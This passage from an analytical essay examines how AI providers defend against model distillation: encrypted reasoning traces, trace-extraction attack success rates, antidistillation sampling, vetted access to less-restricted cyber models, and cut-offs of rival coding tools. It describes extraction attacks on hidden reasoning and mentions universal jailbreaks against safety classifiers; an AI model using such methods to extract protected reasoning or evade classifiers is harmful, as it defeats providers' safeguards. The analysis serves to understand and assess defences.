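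A provider loses revenue from mistaken bans as well as correct ones. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens, according to The Tribune. At 7,000 tokens per exchange, the length assumed for the cost estimates above, two trillion tokens would be about 286 million exchanges, more than in all the campaigns in Anthropic's September report combined. This suggests that Anthropic is willing to lose paying customers to prevent copying. But the total is little evidence of how accurate the bans are, since it would also include any honest customers Anthropic mistook for part of a network.

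### Privacy and promises not to keep data

To find copiers, a provider has to examine everyone's requests. Programs do most of this, but employees may read what the programs flag. In the example where 0.01% of requests are copying, about 92% of the flagged requests would come from honest customers, and those requests might contain unpublished code, medical notes or a company's plans.

Linking accounts can also expose people who thought they were anonymous. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers who were presumably trying to hide, and the same methods would probably work at least as well on a journalist or dissident with a pseudonymous account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports an X user's remark that Anthropic seemed to be announcing how easily it could de-anonymise its users. That goes a bit far, since Anthropic didn't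 say in its disclosure how much work the tracing took, and many customers give their names when they pay.

Some business customers buy access under zero-data-retention terms, under which the provider generally doesn't keep their prompts and answers after it has replied. A classifier can still work under these terms, because it can check a request while the model is answering it and then discard the text.

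Linking accounts is harder if the provider has deleted old prompts. It can still compare billing records, which include payment details, times and token counts, but it can't search last month's prompts for a template. It could store a fingerprint of each prompt, a string of numbers calculated from the text, and compare those. This would catch variations on a template only if similar prompts had similar fingerprints, but such fingerprints would reveal something about what the customer was asking. Storing them may break a promise not to retain data, depending on the contract, which a bank's lawyers may interpret differently from the provider.

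Deleting the text also makes appeals harder. If the provider has kept only a note that the classifier flagged 300 requests, its staff can't check whether the classifier was right. The customer would have to supply their own records, which the provider would have trouble verifying. Offering to store only flagged requests, and only for a few weeks, seems a reasonable compromise, but most of the stored text might again belong to honest customers because so few customers are copiers.

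Zero-retention terms would attract a copier for the same reasons they appeal to a bank. A provider can reduce this risk by offering the terms only to businesses it knows well and by watching those accounts' billing patterns. That won't help if someone steals a key from one of those businesses, because the thief's prompts wouldn't be kept either.

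## Hiding the reasoning and altering the answers

A provider that suspects a customer of copying its model can refuse the request, close the account, or keep serving the customer but make the replies less useful as training data. Providers already do the last of these to everyone by hiding their models' reasoning. American security agencies have also advised them to alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, which is much more questionable.

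### Why copiers want the reasoning

Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for training a copy, according to The Tribune. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports a similar view from the security company Xint, which says raw reasoning is much richer training data than final answers because it includes abandoned approaches and corrections.

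A reasoning trace also gives the student model more to imitate. If the answer to a mathematics problem is "42", the student has about one token to learn from, and a 5,000-token trace adds 5,000 more.

### From visible traces to encrypted ones

The first reasoning models differed in how much of their reasoning customers could read. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces in September 2024, while Anthropic let users read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in full in early 2025. Most closed models now provide a summary of the reasoning instead, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026).

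The full trace still leaves the provider's servers, but in encrypted form. The API keeps no memory between requests, and a model halfway through a long task needs its earlier reasoning. The exchange works like this:

1. The model writes its reasoning and its answer.
2. The provider encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer along with the answer. Anthropic calls the encrypted record a thinking block.
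3. The customer's software stores the block, which it can't read.
4. With the next message, the software sends back the conversation and the block.
5. The provider decrypts the block, and the model carries on from where it was.

This saves the provider from storing the reasoning, as Tom's Hardware explains. It also lets copiers collect encrypted traces in bulk and look for ways to get them decrypted. During 2026, both copiers and independent researchers recovered hidden traces. When the providers learned how this had been done, they closed those routes, most recently at OpenAI on 23 October.

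Some of this text may have ended up in a competitor's model. For certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* in The Indian Express. The researchers who found the resemblance said it couldn't establish that Moonshot had distilled those models.

Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict where a customer can use an encrypted reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the API checks that a thinking block comes back with the same messages, tools and standing instructions that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models discard the reasoning that followed an edited message. OpenAI also stops older models with weaker protections from reading the new models' traces, and Anthropic has a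 similar rule.

On four of its models, Anthropic also makes a thinking block unreadable outside the account that created it and any linked accounts, so a banned reseller can't take its stored blocks to a new account.

On Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models, Anthropic's ban on editing so far applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because the company sees the most distillation among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all API accounts. The ban also covers customers who buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, an advantage over identity checks, which depend on the company making the sale. Tom's Hardware reported that in September OpenAI still had to ensure that the versions its partners host have the same protections as its own.

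### How much reasoning still gets out

In November 2026 OpenAI published the results of an internal test of its new protections, in which six models automatically attacked OpenAI's own models and adapted their attempts to the replies. The table gives the average success rates that OKDiario reports, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Attempts per success, before and after |
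|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | About 2, then 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 4, then 111 |

If these rates held outside the test, a copier would have to make hundreds of attempts to get one trace, and each attempt would give OpenAI another chance to notice. But the rates are averages. A rate of 0.2% could mean that every kind of attack occasionally works, or that one rare kind works nearly every time. A copier who found such an attack could keep using it until OpenAI noticed.

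As part of the new safeguards, OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still explaining its answers to people who ask for ordinary reasons. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, including data it passes to outside tools. OpenAI says it is also adding some of these improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so that model is now less exposed than the table's first column indicates.

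Anthropic's estimate of a 90% to 99% fall in harvested data comes from real traffic, though the company calls the evidence early. A copier who could once have collected 20 billion reasoning tokens, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, would now get between 200 million and 2 billion, and the upper figure is still a lot of training data.

Anthropic's estimate leaves out any extraction the company hasn't recognised. KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited the figures, and that a fall in extraction on Anthropic's platform doesn't prove that copiers have given up or aren't using other providers. OpenAI's results are also self-reported. The improvements are probably real and large, since both companies describe specific changes that should make extraction harder, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

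### What a student learns without the traces

Hiding reasoning traces protects a provider only if a student model learns much less without them. OpenAI studied this for cybersecurity skills by training two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other received only what a customer would see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with its tools.

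After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better. After further training by reinforcement learning, it was ahead only at the largest computing budget tested, and the student trained on the summaries did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable describes these as inference budgets, meaning the computing a student can use when it answers a question, not the computing used to train it.

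OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of attack skills. That seems fair for a copier who wants the best performance and will pay for long answers. But a copier who wants a cheap, fast model might lose nothing by having only the summaries. Both students also learnt from the teacher, so comparing them can't show how much a copier gains from the visible text alone.

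Experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest why further training can narrow the gap. They trained small models on mathematics using imitation, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always beat imitation alone, and the combination did best.

Imitation increased the range of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made the student solve them more reliably. A student that has imitated poorer text may therefore catch up during reinforcement learning, as long as it produces enough correct answers to reinforce. This supports the think tank CNAS's argument that copying gives a student a better start in reinforcement learning, at least for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

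### Altering the text on purpose

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillation attempts to make the campaigns less effective. Anthropic had said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers. At least one Claude user took this to mean that people the company flagged would get deliberately worse answers.

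A well-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Antidistillation Sampling*. When a model generates text, several different tokens would often do equally well. The method favours the ones that would do most harm to a student trained on them. It gives each candidate token y a score:

score(y) = log p(y) ÷ τ + λ × h(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the teacher assigns to the token, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The term h(y) estimates how much worse a student would perform after training on the token, and λ sets how much weight this estimate gets. The model picks each token with a probability proportional to e raised to the token's score. When λ is zero, this is ordinary sampling.

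The provider doesn't have the copier's student model, so it estimates the harm with a stand-in called a proxy student:

h(y) ≈ (log q′(y) − log q(y)) ÷ ε

where q(y) is the proxy's probability for the token, and q′(y) is its probability after a small change to the proxy, of size ε, that makes it worse at some chosen task. If the worsened proxy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, then training on that token should make a student worse in a similar way.

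Suppose, with invented figures, that τ is 1 and the teacher gives 50% to token A, 40% to token B and 10% to everything else. If B would harm a student and the method adds 0.5 to B's score, B's probability rises to about 52% and A's falls to about 40%. The same bonus would raise a nonsensical token's probability from 0.01% to less than 0.02%. The text should therefore still look plausible, at least when λ is small.

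### What the alteration costs

The teacher also gets worse, because it more often passes over the token it would otherwise have chosen. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. That is a much better trade-off than simply making the teacher's choices more random, but few customers would accept a product that had lost a fifth of its accuracy.

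Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage lasts. They altered a small teacher's text at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Right after imitation, each student did worse than one trained on unaltered text. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with that student. They also did better than a student that had never imitated the teacher, so the copier would still have gained from the altered text.

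The damage persisted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher itself performed very badly. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider. Their models were tiny by commercial standards and did only mathematics, so the result may not hold for a large model that writes software. Still, the method failed at every strength a provider might use, which is a bad sign.

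Measuring the teacher's accuracy can also understate how much alteration degrades its output. According to *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), a teacher under antidistillation sampling can reach the correct final answer while the reasoning it shows gets worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes broken syntax and chains of repetition in traces altered by existing methods. A customer who reads such a trace will trust the model less, and a copier can use the same flaws to identify altered text, then discard it or request a new response.

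Researchers have tried to make the changes less obvious. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes removing sentences that strongly influence the model's later reasoning but repeat information found elsewhere, so a person can still follow the trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting traces can reduce a student's accuracy by up to 61.3%. But Javaheri and colleagues say all the earlier work they know of tested students before any reinforcement learning. If that includes the 61.3% result, the accuracy loss that remains after reinforcement learning could be much smaller.

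These methods also mostly depend on customers being able to see the reasoning. The leading providers now hide it, so they would have to alter the summaries or the answers instead. Altering answers affects customers more, because they will run an altered program but might never read a clumsy line in a trace.

### The wrongly suspected customer

An honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would pay full price for worse answers without knowing it. A customer who is refused at least knows that something is wrong, and one who is banned can appeal. But altering answers only works if the provider keeps it secret, because a copier who knew about it would discard the data. When copying is rare, most flags fall on honest customers, so most of the altered answers could go to them.

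Some ordinary users would get bad answers even if the provider had correctly identified an account used for copying. Resellers mix copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude, so an engineer who thought he was using Kimi could receive altered code.

The security agencies say that copiers already run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Where a short program can verify an answer, as in arithmetic, a copier can discard the wrong ones automatically. Altering answers works best when they are hard to check, as with a long legal analysis or a large piece of software. But an honest customer is also least likely to notice a mistake in these answers, and may act on it.

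Altering answers has one advantage over banning accounts. A reseller can replace a banned account within hours, but a copier that doesn't know some of its data is bad may waste an expensive training run on it. The possibility of altered answers might make copiers spend money checking everything they collect, even if providers rarely altered anything. But honest customers would know about the possibility too, and a hospital or a bank could reasonably refuse to buy from a company that sometimes gives bad answers on purpose.

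Open refusal seems better than secretly altering answers in nearly every case. If the evidence against an account is weak, the provider has no good excuse for secretly selling it bad answers, and if the evidence is strong, the provider can close the whole network of accounts. For cases in between, it could withhold reasoning summaries and tell the customer why. The main defences that Anthropic and OpenAI described in October and November are refusals, restrictions on reasoning and account bans. Neither company presented secretly altered answers as a main defence.

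Leaving out parts of an answer can harm legitimate users, even when the provider does so openly. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a proof. A researcher may want every step for their work, and a copier may want every step to train a model, so removing some steps harms both. Javaheri and colleagues also expect customers to prefer a better model with weaker defences to a safer one that is harder to use, which limits how much any one provider can strengthen its defences.

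### What honest developers lose

Hidden reasoning makes mistakes harder to trace. If an agent deletes the wrong file, a developer who can read its full reasoning might see that it confused two similar names. A developer who can read only a summary might learn just that the agent cleaned up old files, and would then have to guess at the cause, change the instructions and run the task again.

Hidden reasoning also makes audits harder. A company that uses a model to sort insurance claims may need to explain why it rejected one, and a summary of the model's reasoning may omit the important part. The full trace may not faithfully show how the model reached its answer either, but it would give an auditor more to examine. The company's records contain only an encrypted copy of the trace, which an auditor can't read.

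The new restrictions on editing affect software that changes a conversation while it is running. Anthropic names three common reasons for doing this:

- Compaction, in which the software replaces old messages with a summary because the conversation has become too long.
- Reminders that the software inserts into earlier parts of the conversation.
- Changes to the set of tools the model can use.

On the affected Claude models, each of these can now produce an error. A developer can have the API drop the thinking blocks instead, and the model then continues without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. For example, an agent that had to repeat 3,000 tokens of reasoning after each of 100 edits would add $6 to the bill at Opus 5.5's list price.

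Anthropic offers its own compaction service and a way to change tools mid-conversation, both still in beta. Developers who adapt their software may save money, because the API can reuse stored text more often when the earlier conversation stays the same. But adapting takes work and makes them more dependent on Anthropic's way of managing a conversation. Users of Claude Code and the Claude app don't have to change anything.

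Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for developers to switch between models. A developer might save money by having a strong new model plan a task and an older, cheaper one carry it out. If the older model can't read the planner's reasoning, it has to work from the visible plan or reason through the problem again. A Claude Code user who changes accounts mid-session has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the next reply is slower and uses more tokens.

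## Selling the strongest capabilities only to approved customers

A criminal and a hospital's security team can both ask a model how to exploit a software flaw, so a refusal may block either one. Providers have started to deal with this by selling two versions of a model. Anyone can buy the version that refuses such requests, while approved customers get one that refuses fewer of them. So far providers use this vetted access mainly for cybersecurity and biology, where a single bad customer could do serious damage, and it does much less to prevent the copying of models.

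### OpenAI's programmes for cyber defenders

In April 2026, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. These users got a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work, such as examining a compiled program for malware without its source code.

OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. In August, OpenAI gave the Red tier GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that can find flaws unknown to a program's makers and combine several into a working attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates on all the leading models.

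Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only businesses can apply for Red. OpenAI may ask applicants about their identity, their security work and how they plan to use the models. It also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The table shows what approval gave customers at the end of November 2026.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
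|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

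OpenAI has tightened access as its models have improved. It delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because of the model's hacking abilities, then released it in September as its first model above its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. Vetted companies in Daybreak got Astra first and paying ChatGPT users followed, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI ships GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI planned to restrict GPT-6.2 Astra's more permissive settings further. At launch, the model would refuse fewer cybersecurity requests only for the smaller group with Red approval, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

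Approved customers still have to switch on the reduced refusals, and they may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They can't resell the access or build it into a product for their own customers. OpenAI sets no separate price in the programme's terms, and it warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Customers using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also send their requests from approved network addresses. A stolen or rented key therefore won't work from a reseller's server. The reseller would need to route its traffic through the customer's network, which is harder to arrange and easier for the customer to notice.

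### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 comes without the cybersecurity safeguards.

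Tom's Guide's *Claude Fable 5 is here* called this split new because AI companies had previously released a single model and adjusted the filters around it. A provider loses less goodwill by handing a request to a weaker model than by refusing it. The customer still gets an answer and, unlike a customer whose answers the provider secretly alters, knows it isn't the best one available.

Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered the safeguards. But most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist paying for Fable may rarely have been able to use it for biology.

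Anthropic first gave access to Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. These partners already had an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Hayden Field of The Verge described that model's users as "a handful of large companies, including Nvidia, Apple, and JPMorgan Chase". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also described the group getting Mythos 5 as small. Anthropic had been adding partners periodically, and planned a programme with a more systematic way for security organisations to apply. It consults the US government about expanding access.

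For biology, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers access to a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards. This version would keep the cyber safeguards, so a vaccine researcher wouldn't also get a model that helps with hacking.

Approved customers pay no premium. At launch, a million tokens cost $10 as input and $50 as output on either model. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much, so the Glasswing partners got a large price cut. Anthropic later suspended access to both models, apologised for the disruption and then restored access. It has since continued the pairing with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

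Selling one model under two names relies heavily on the classifiers, because anyone who gets past them has roughly what the approved customers have. Anthropic says outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent such tricks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

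Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, including those sent through cloud companies. It promises to use them only for safety, log every time an employee looks at them, and delete them afterwards in almost all cases. A bank that insists on zero data retention must therefore use a weaker Claude model. The stored text should make it easier to link accounts used to copy models, but Anthropic will also hold a month of confidential work from its best customers.

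A copier loses little by being unable to buy Mythos. Anthropic says Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos in sessions where no classifier intervenes, and a developer training a coding model mostly wants good code, which anyone can get by buying access to Fable. If the distillation classifier catches a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and that answer may still be better than anything the copier's own model could write. Vetting customers therefore restricts access to a few dangerous skills but not to the skills that competitors most want to copy.

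### Google's selected partners

Google also restricted the first release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Its Fairwind Program, which covers a different model, shows more clearly how it vets customers. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the programme on 2 September with more than 650 partners. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which works with Google's CodeMender tool to find and repair software flaws. Google gives priority to governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals and power networks, and large technology platforms.

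Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company runs background checks on an organisation's security history and record of ethical behaviour. Partners must use a phishing-resistant login method, track which employees use the model, and limit it to their own security teams. They can't share or sell their access. Google doesn't list a price in either description, though Flynn claims the model costs a fraction as much to run as a traditional frontier model.

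### Why providers vet only some customers

A background check on a company takes hours of skilled work, and the cost hardly depends on how much the company will buy. If vetting a customer costs V and the provider keeps a share m of the customer's spending as profit, vetting pays for itself once the customer has spent

V ÷ m

Suppose, with invented figures, that vetting a customer costs $5,000 and the provider keeps half of what the customer spends. The customer must spend $10,000 before the provider recovers that cost, which takes less than four days for a bank that spends $1 million a year but 20 years for a freelance security tester who spends $500 a year. Vetting a million small customers would cost $5 billion.

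Selling two versions avoids that cost. The mass-market version needs only light checks because dangerous requests don't work on it, and the provider saves the expensive checks for customers whose contracts are large enough to cover them. OpenAI's tiers fit this pattern. Individuals can apply for Blue, while Red is for organisations and, according to OpenAI, requires stronger verification. Google's route through a Cloud account team also fits, since a sales representative who already knows the customer can do part of the checking.

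Profit can't be the whole explanation, though. A company that only wanted more revenue from security teams would charge them more for the unrestricted version, but Anthropic charges the same for both versions. The thousands of individuals in OpenAI's programme probably bring in very little revenue.

Providers also release models in stages because they are short of computing capacity. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra for it after that, until the company had more capacity. Anthropic gave demand rather than safety as the reason.

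### Who gets in and who waits

One objection to vetted access is that it helps organisations that already have good security. JPMorgan Chase can afford a large security department with or without Mythos. Small software firms, regional hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source code usually can't, and they face the same attackers. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* points out that open-source maintainers and small research teams often have serious defensive responsibilities but not the staff of a big bank.

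The access rules suit academics poorly. A professor who studies software flaws can get Daybreak Blue as an individual, but this access doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. Google allows academic research under Fairwind but limits access to an organisation's internal security, incident response and penetration testing teams, so a university's IT department might qualify even if its computer scientists don't.

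Location also affects access. Fairwind has partners around the world, but a hospital must be a Google Cloud customer before it can apply. An organisation in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell can't officially get even the public version. And because Anthropic consults the US government on who gets Mythos, a foreign company's chances may depend partly on its country's relations with the US.

Providers also affect competition between their customers. If one security consultancy gets a model that finds flaws in hours and a rival has to wait six months for it, the rival will probably lose clients, however good its staff are.

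OpenAI replies that objective identity checks let it offer broad access without arbitrary gatekeeping, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of its April announcement. That was a decent argument for a programme that admitted thousands of individuals, but it is weaker for Daybreak, because an identity check can't show how much someone would "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI has to judge that itself, and reasonable reviewers could easily disagree.

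OpenAI has also tried to help smaller defenders pay for access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. VPNCentral reports that the first recipients included Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. These are specialist security companies, so some of the money went to firms other than the largest ones, though not many unpaid maintainers received any in that first round.

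Google says any Cloud customer can use CodeMender with its publicly available models, so an organisation outside Fairwind gets a weaker version of the same service. Google's charity arm has put $36 million into 35 cybersecurity clinics, which have supported more than 1,250 American hospitals, public school districts and local utilities. The clinics' help is probably more useful to a small hospital than access to a model it has no staff to run, but it doesn't reach hospitals outside the United States.

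The best argument for starting with large companies is that their work protects other people. If Apple uses Mythos to fix a flaw in its phones, everyone with an iPhone is safer. Google makes this argument for including widely used technology platforms among the first to get access. The argument doesn't apply to software that only one organisation uses, such as a hospital's own booking system, and it is weaker for banks than for companies whose code runs on a billion devices.

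Giving defenders a few months' head start seems justified when a model is much better at finding flaws than the one before. The case for leaving other people out weakens as the delay goes on, particularly if they don't know why they were refused. Google promises to reply only to eligible applicants who meet its criteria, so the others may never hear back. Publishing criteria and setting a deadline for decisions would take providers little effort and would make it easier to tell caution from favouritism.

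### Anthropic and Windsurf

Providers sometimes refuse a customer because of who owns it, regardless of what it plans to do with the model. The two best-known cases involve coding tools, which let programmers choose among several companies' models. The companies that make these tools are large customers of the model providers, but often compete with the providers' own coding products.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* that Windsurf was still independent, as far as anyone publicly knew. The purchase later fell through.

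Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, openly explained the decision, saying it would be "odd" for his company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also cited a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry.

Competition explains this decision much better than security does. Kaplan said Anthropic wanted lasting partnerships and didn't accuse Windsurf of breaking any rules. The shortage of computing capacity may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf days after the takeover report.

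The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep data generated by Claude away from OpenAI. That would have been a sensible worry, because a coding tool can see both the programmer's requests and the model's answers. But Windsurf's users could still connect their own Claude API keys, including for the newer Claude Sonnet 4. If Windsurf's software could record those exchanges, cutting Windsurf's access reduced the data OpenAI might have got but did not eliminate it.

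### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI faced a similar question in August 2026, when Elon Musk's SpaceX, which already owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company that makes Cursor, a rival to OpenAI's Codex. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide any new ones before then.

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and cited his admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms on distillation. OpenAI also had to decide quickly, because its contract let it cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership.

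Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could still have connected their own OpenAI keys or used the models through a cloud company. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex.

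OpenAI then changed its mind, letting the November deadline pass and announcing a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get GPT-6 Astra and the newer 6.2 models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report, says the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Sina's *OpenAI与SpaceX合作，旗下模型登陆Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI also mentioned important technical progress. Neither company has explained the protections or disclosed the financial terms.

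OpenAI had a much better security argument with Cursor than Anthropic did with Windsurf, at least if security includes protection against copying. The head of Cursor's new owner had admitted under oath to distilling OpenAI's models, and Cursor would have given the same group a large stream of model answers. OpenAI also gave the longest notice its contract allowed and started supplying its best models again three months later, which a company that only wanted to hurt a rival would have had little reason to do.

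The reversal is harder to explain by security alone, since Musk still owned the company and his record hadn't changed. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

The August notice may have worked mainly as a bargaining position. Letting its right to cancel lapse would have left OpenAI with little leverage over SpaceX, whereas a cut-off date gave SpaceX a reason to accept stricter terms. That would explain both decisions even if OpenAI was sincere in August. The new terms will protect OpenAI's models only if it can detect a breach and is willing to act on it. A custom contract doesn't guarantee compliance, since OpenAI says Twitter broke one under Musk.

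## When guarding access pays better than more training

Identity checks, classifiers and account reviews cost a provider money and drive away some honest customers. The provider could spend the same money on training a better model. Guarding access may be the better investment if a competitor can match the model within weeks by copying it, because the provider then has little time to earn back its training costs.

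American developers spend billions on training and hope to recoup the money through subscriptions and API fees. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that this only works while their best capabilities are largely exclusive to them. Copying should therefore make training less profitable and access control more profitable. It's much less clear whether the effect is big enough to change what a company does.

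### What a longer lead is worth

A simple model shows the trade-off. It's an illustration and doesn't describe any real company.

profit = L × m × (1 − f) − T − A

L is the number of months a new model stays ahead of its competitors. In each of those months, the provider earns a margin m after paying to serve its customers, but loses a share f of that margin because access controls block or deter some customers. Training costs T and the controls cost A.

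Suppose the provider earns $500 million a month (m) during its lead, before paying for training, and the lead lasts four months without controls. It then earns $2 billion. If it spends $50 million on controls and the lead lasts five months, it comes out ahead as long as the share of earnings it loses by driving customers away (f) is below 18%. But if the controls extend the lead by only 0.1 month, or about three days, they bring in just the $50 million they cost, and losing even one customer would make them a bad investment.

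In general, controls that add x months to the lead pay for themselves if

f < (x − A ÷ m) ÷ (L + x)

The table gives this limit for the same $50 million of controls.

| Months added by the controls | Highest affordable f, four-month lead | Highest affordable f, seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 18% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 31.7% | 21.1% |

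A provider with a longer lead can lose fewer customers to access controls before the controls cost it more than they earn. It loses those customers' revenue in every month of the lead, including the months it would have had without the controls.

Losing customers matters more than the $50 million. Anthropic's rule-breaking customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue this year. If the provider in the example lost 7% of its margin by banning such customers, it would need about 12 extra days of lead to break even.

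Extra training might lengthen the lead too, and it wouldn't drive anyone away. If $50 million of training would add t months, controls at the same price are better only when

(L + x) × (1 − f) > L + t

If a provider has a four-month lead, access controls that add a month to it but cost 5% of the margin are worth as much as training that adds 0.75 months. The provider should choose training if it expects training to add more than 0.75 months.

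Copying also reduces what the provider gets from training. If copiers cut every lead in half, research that would have put the provider two months further ahead puts it only one month further ahead. Good controls would restore some of that lost lead, so a company that guards its model well may have a reason to spend more on training. Even in theory, copying doesn't simply shift money from training to access controls.

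### Leads that end without copying

A provider can also lose its lead to a rival that has copied nothing. If OpenAI will overtake Anthropic in four months anyway, keeping Moonshot out for a fifth month adds nothing to L.

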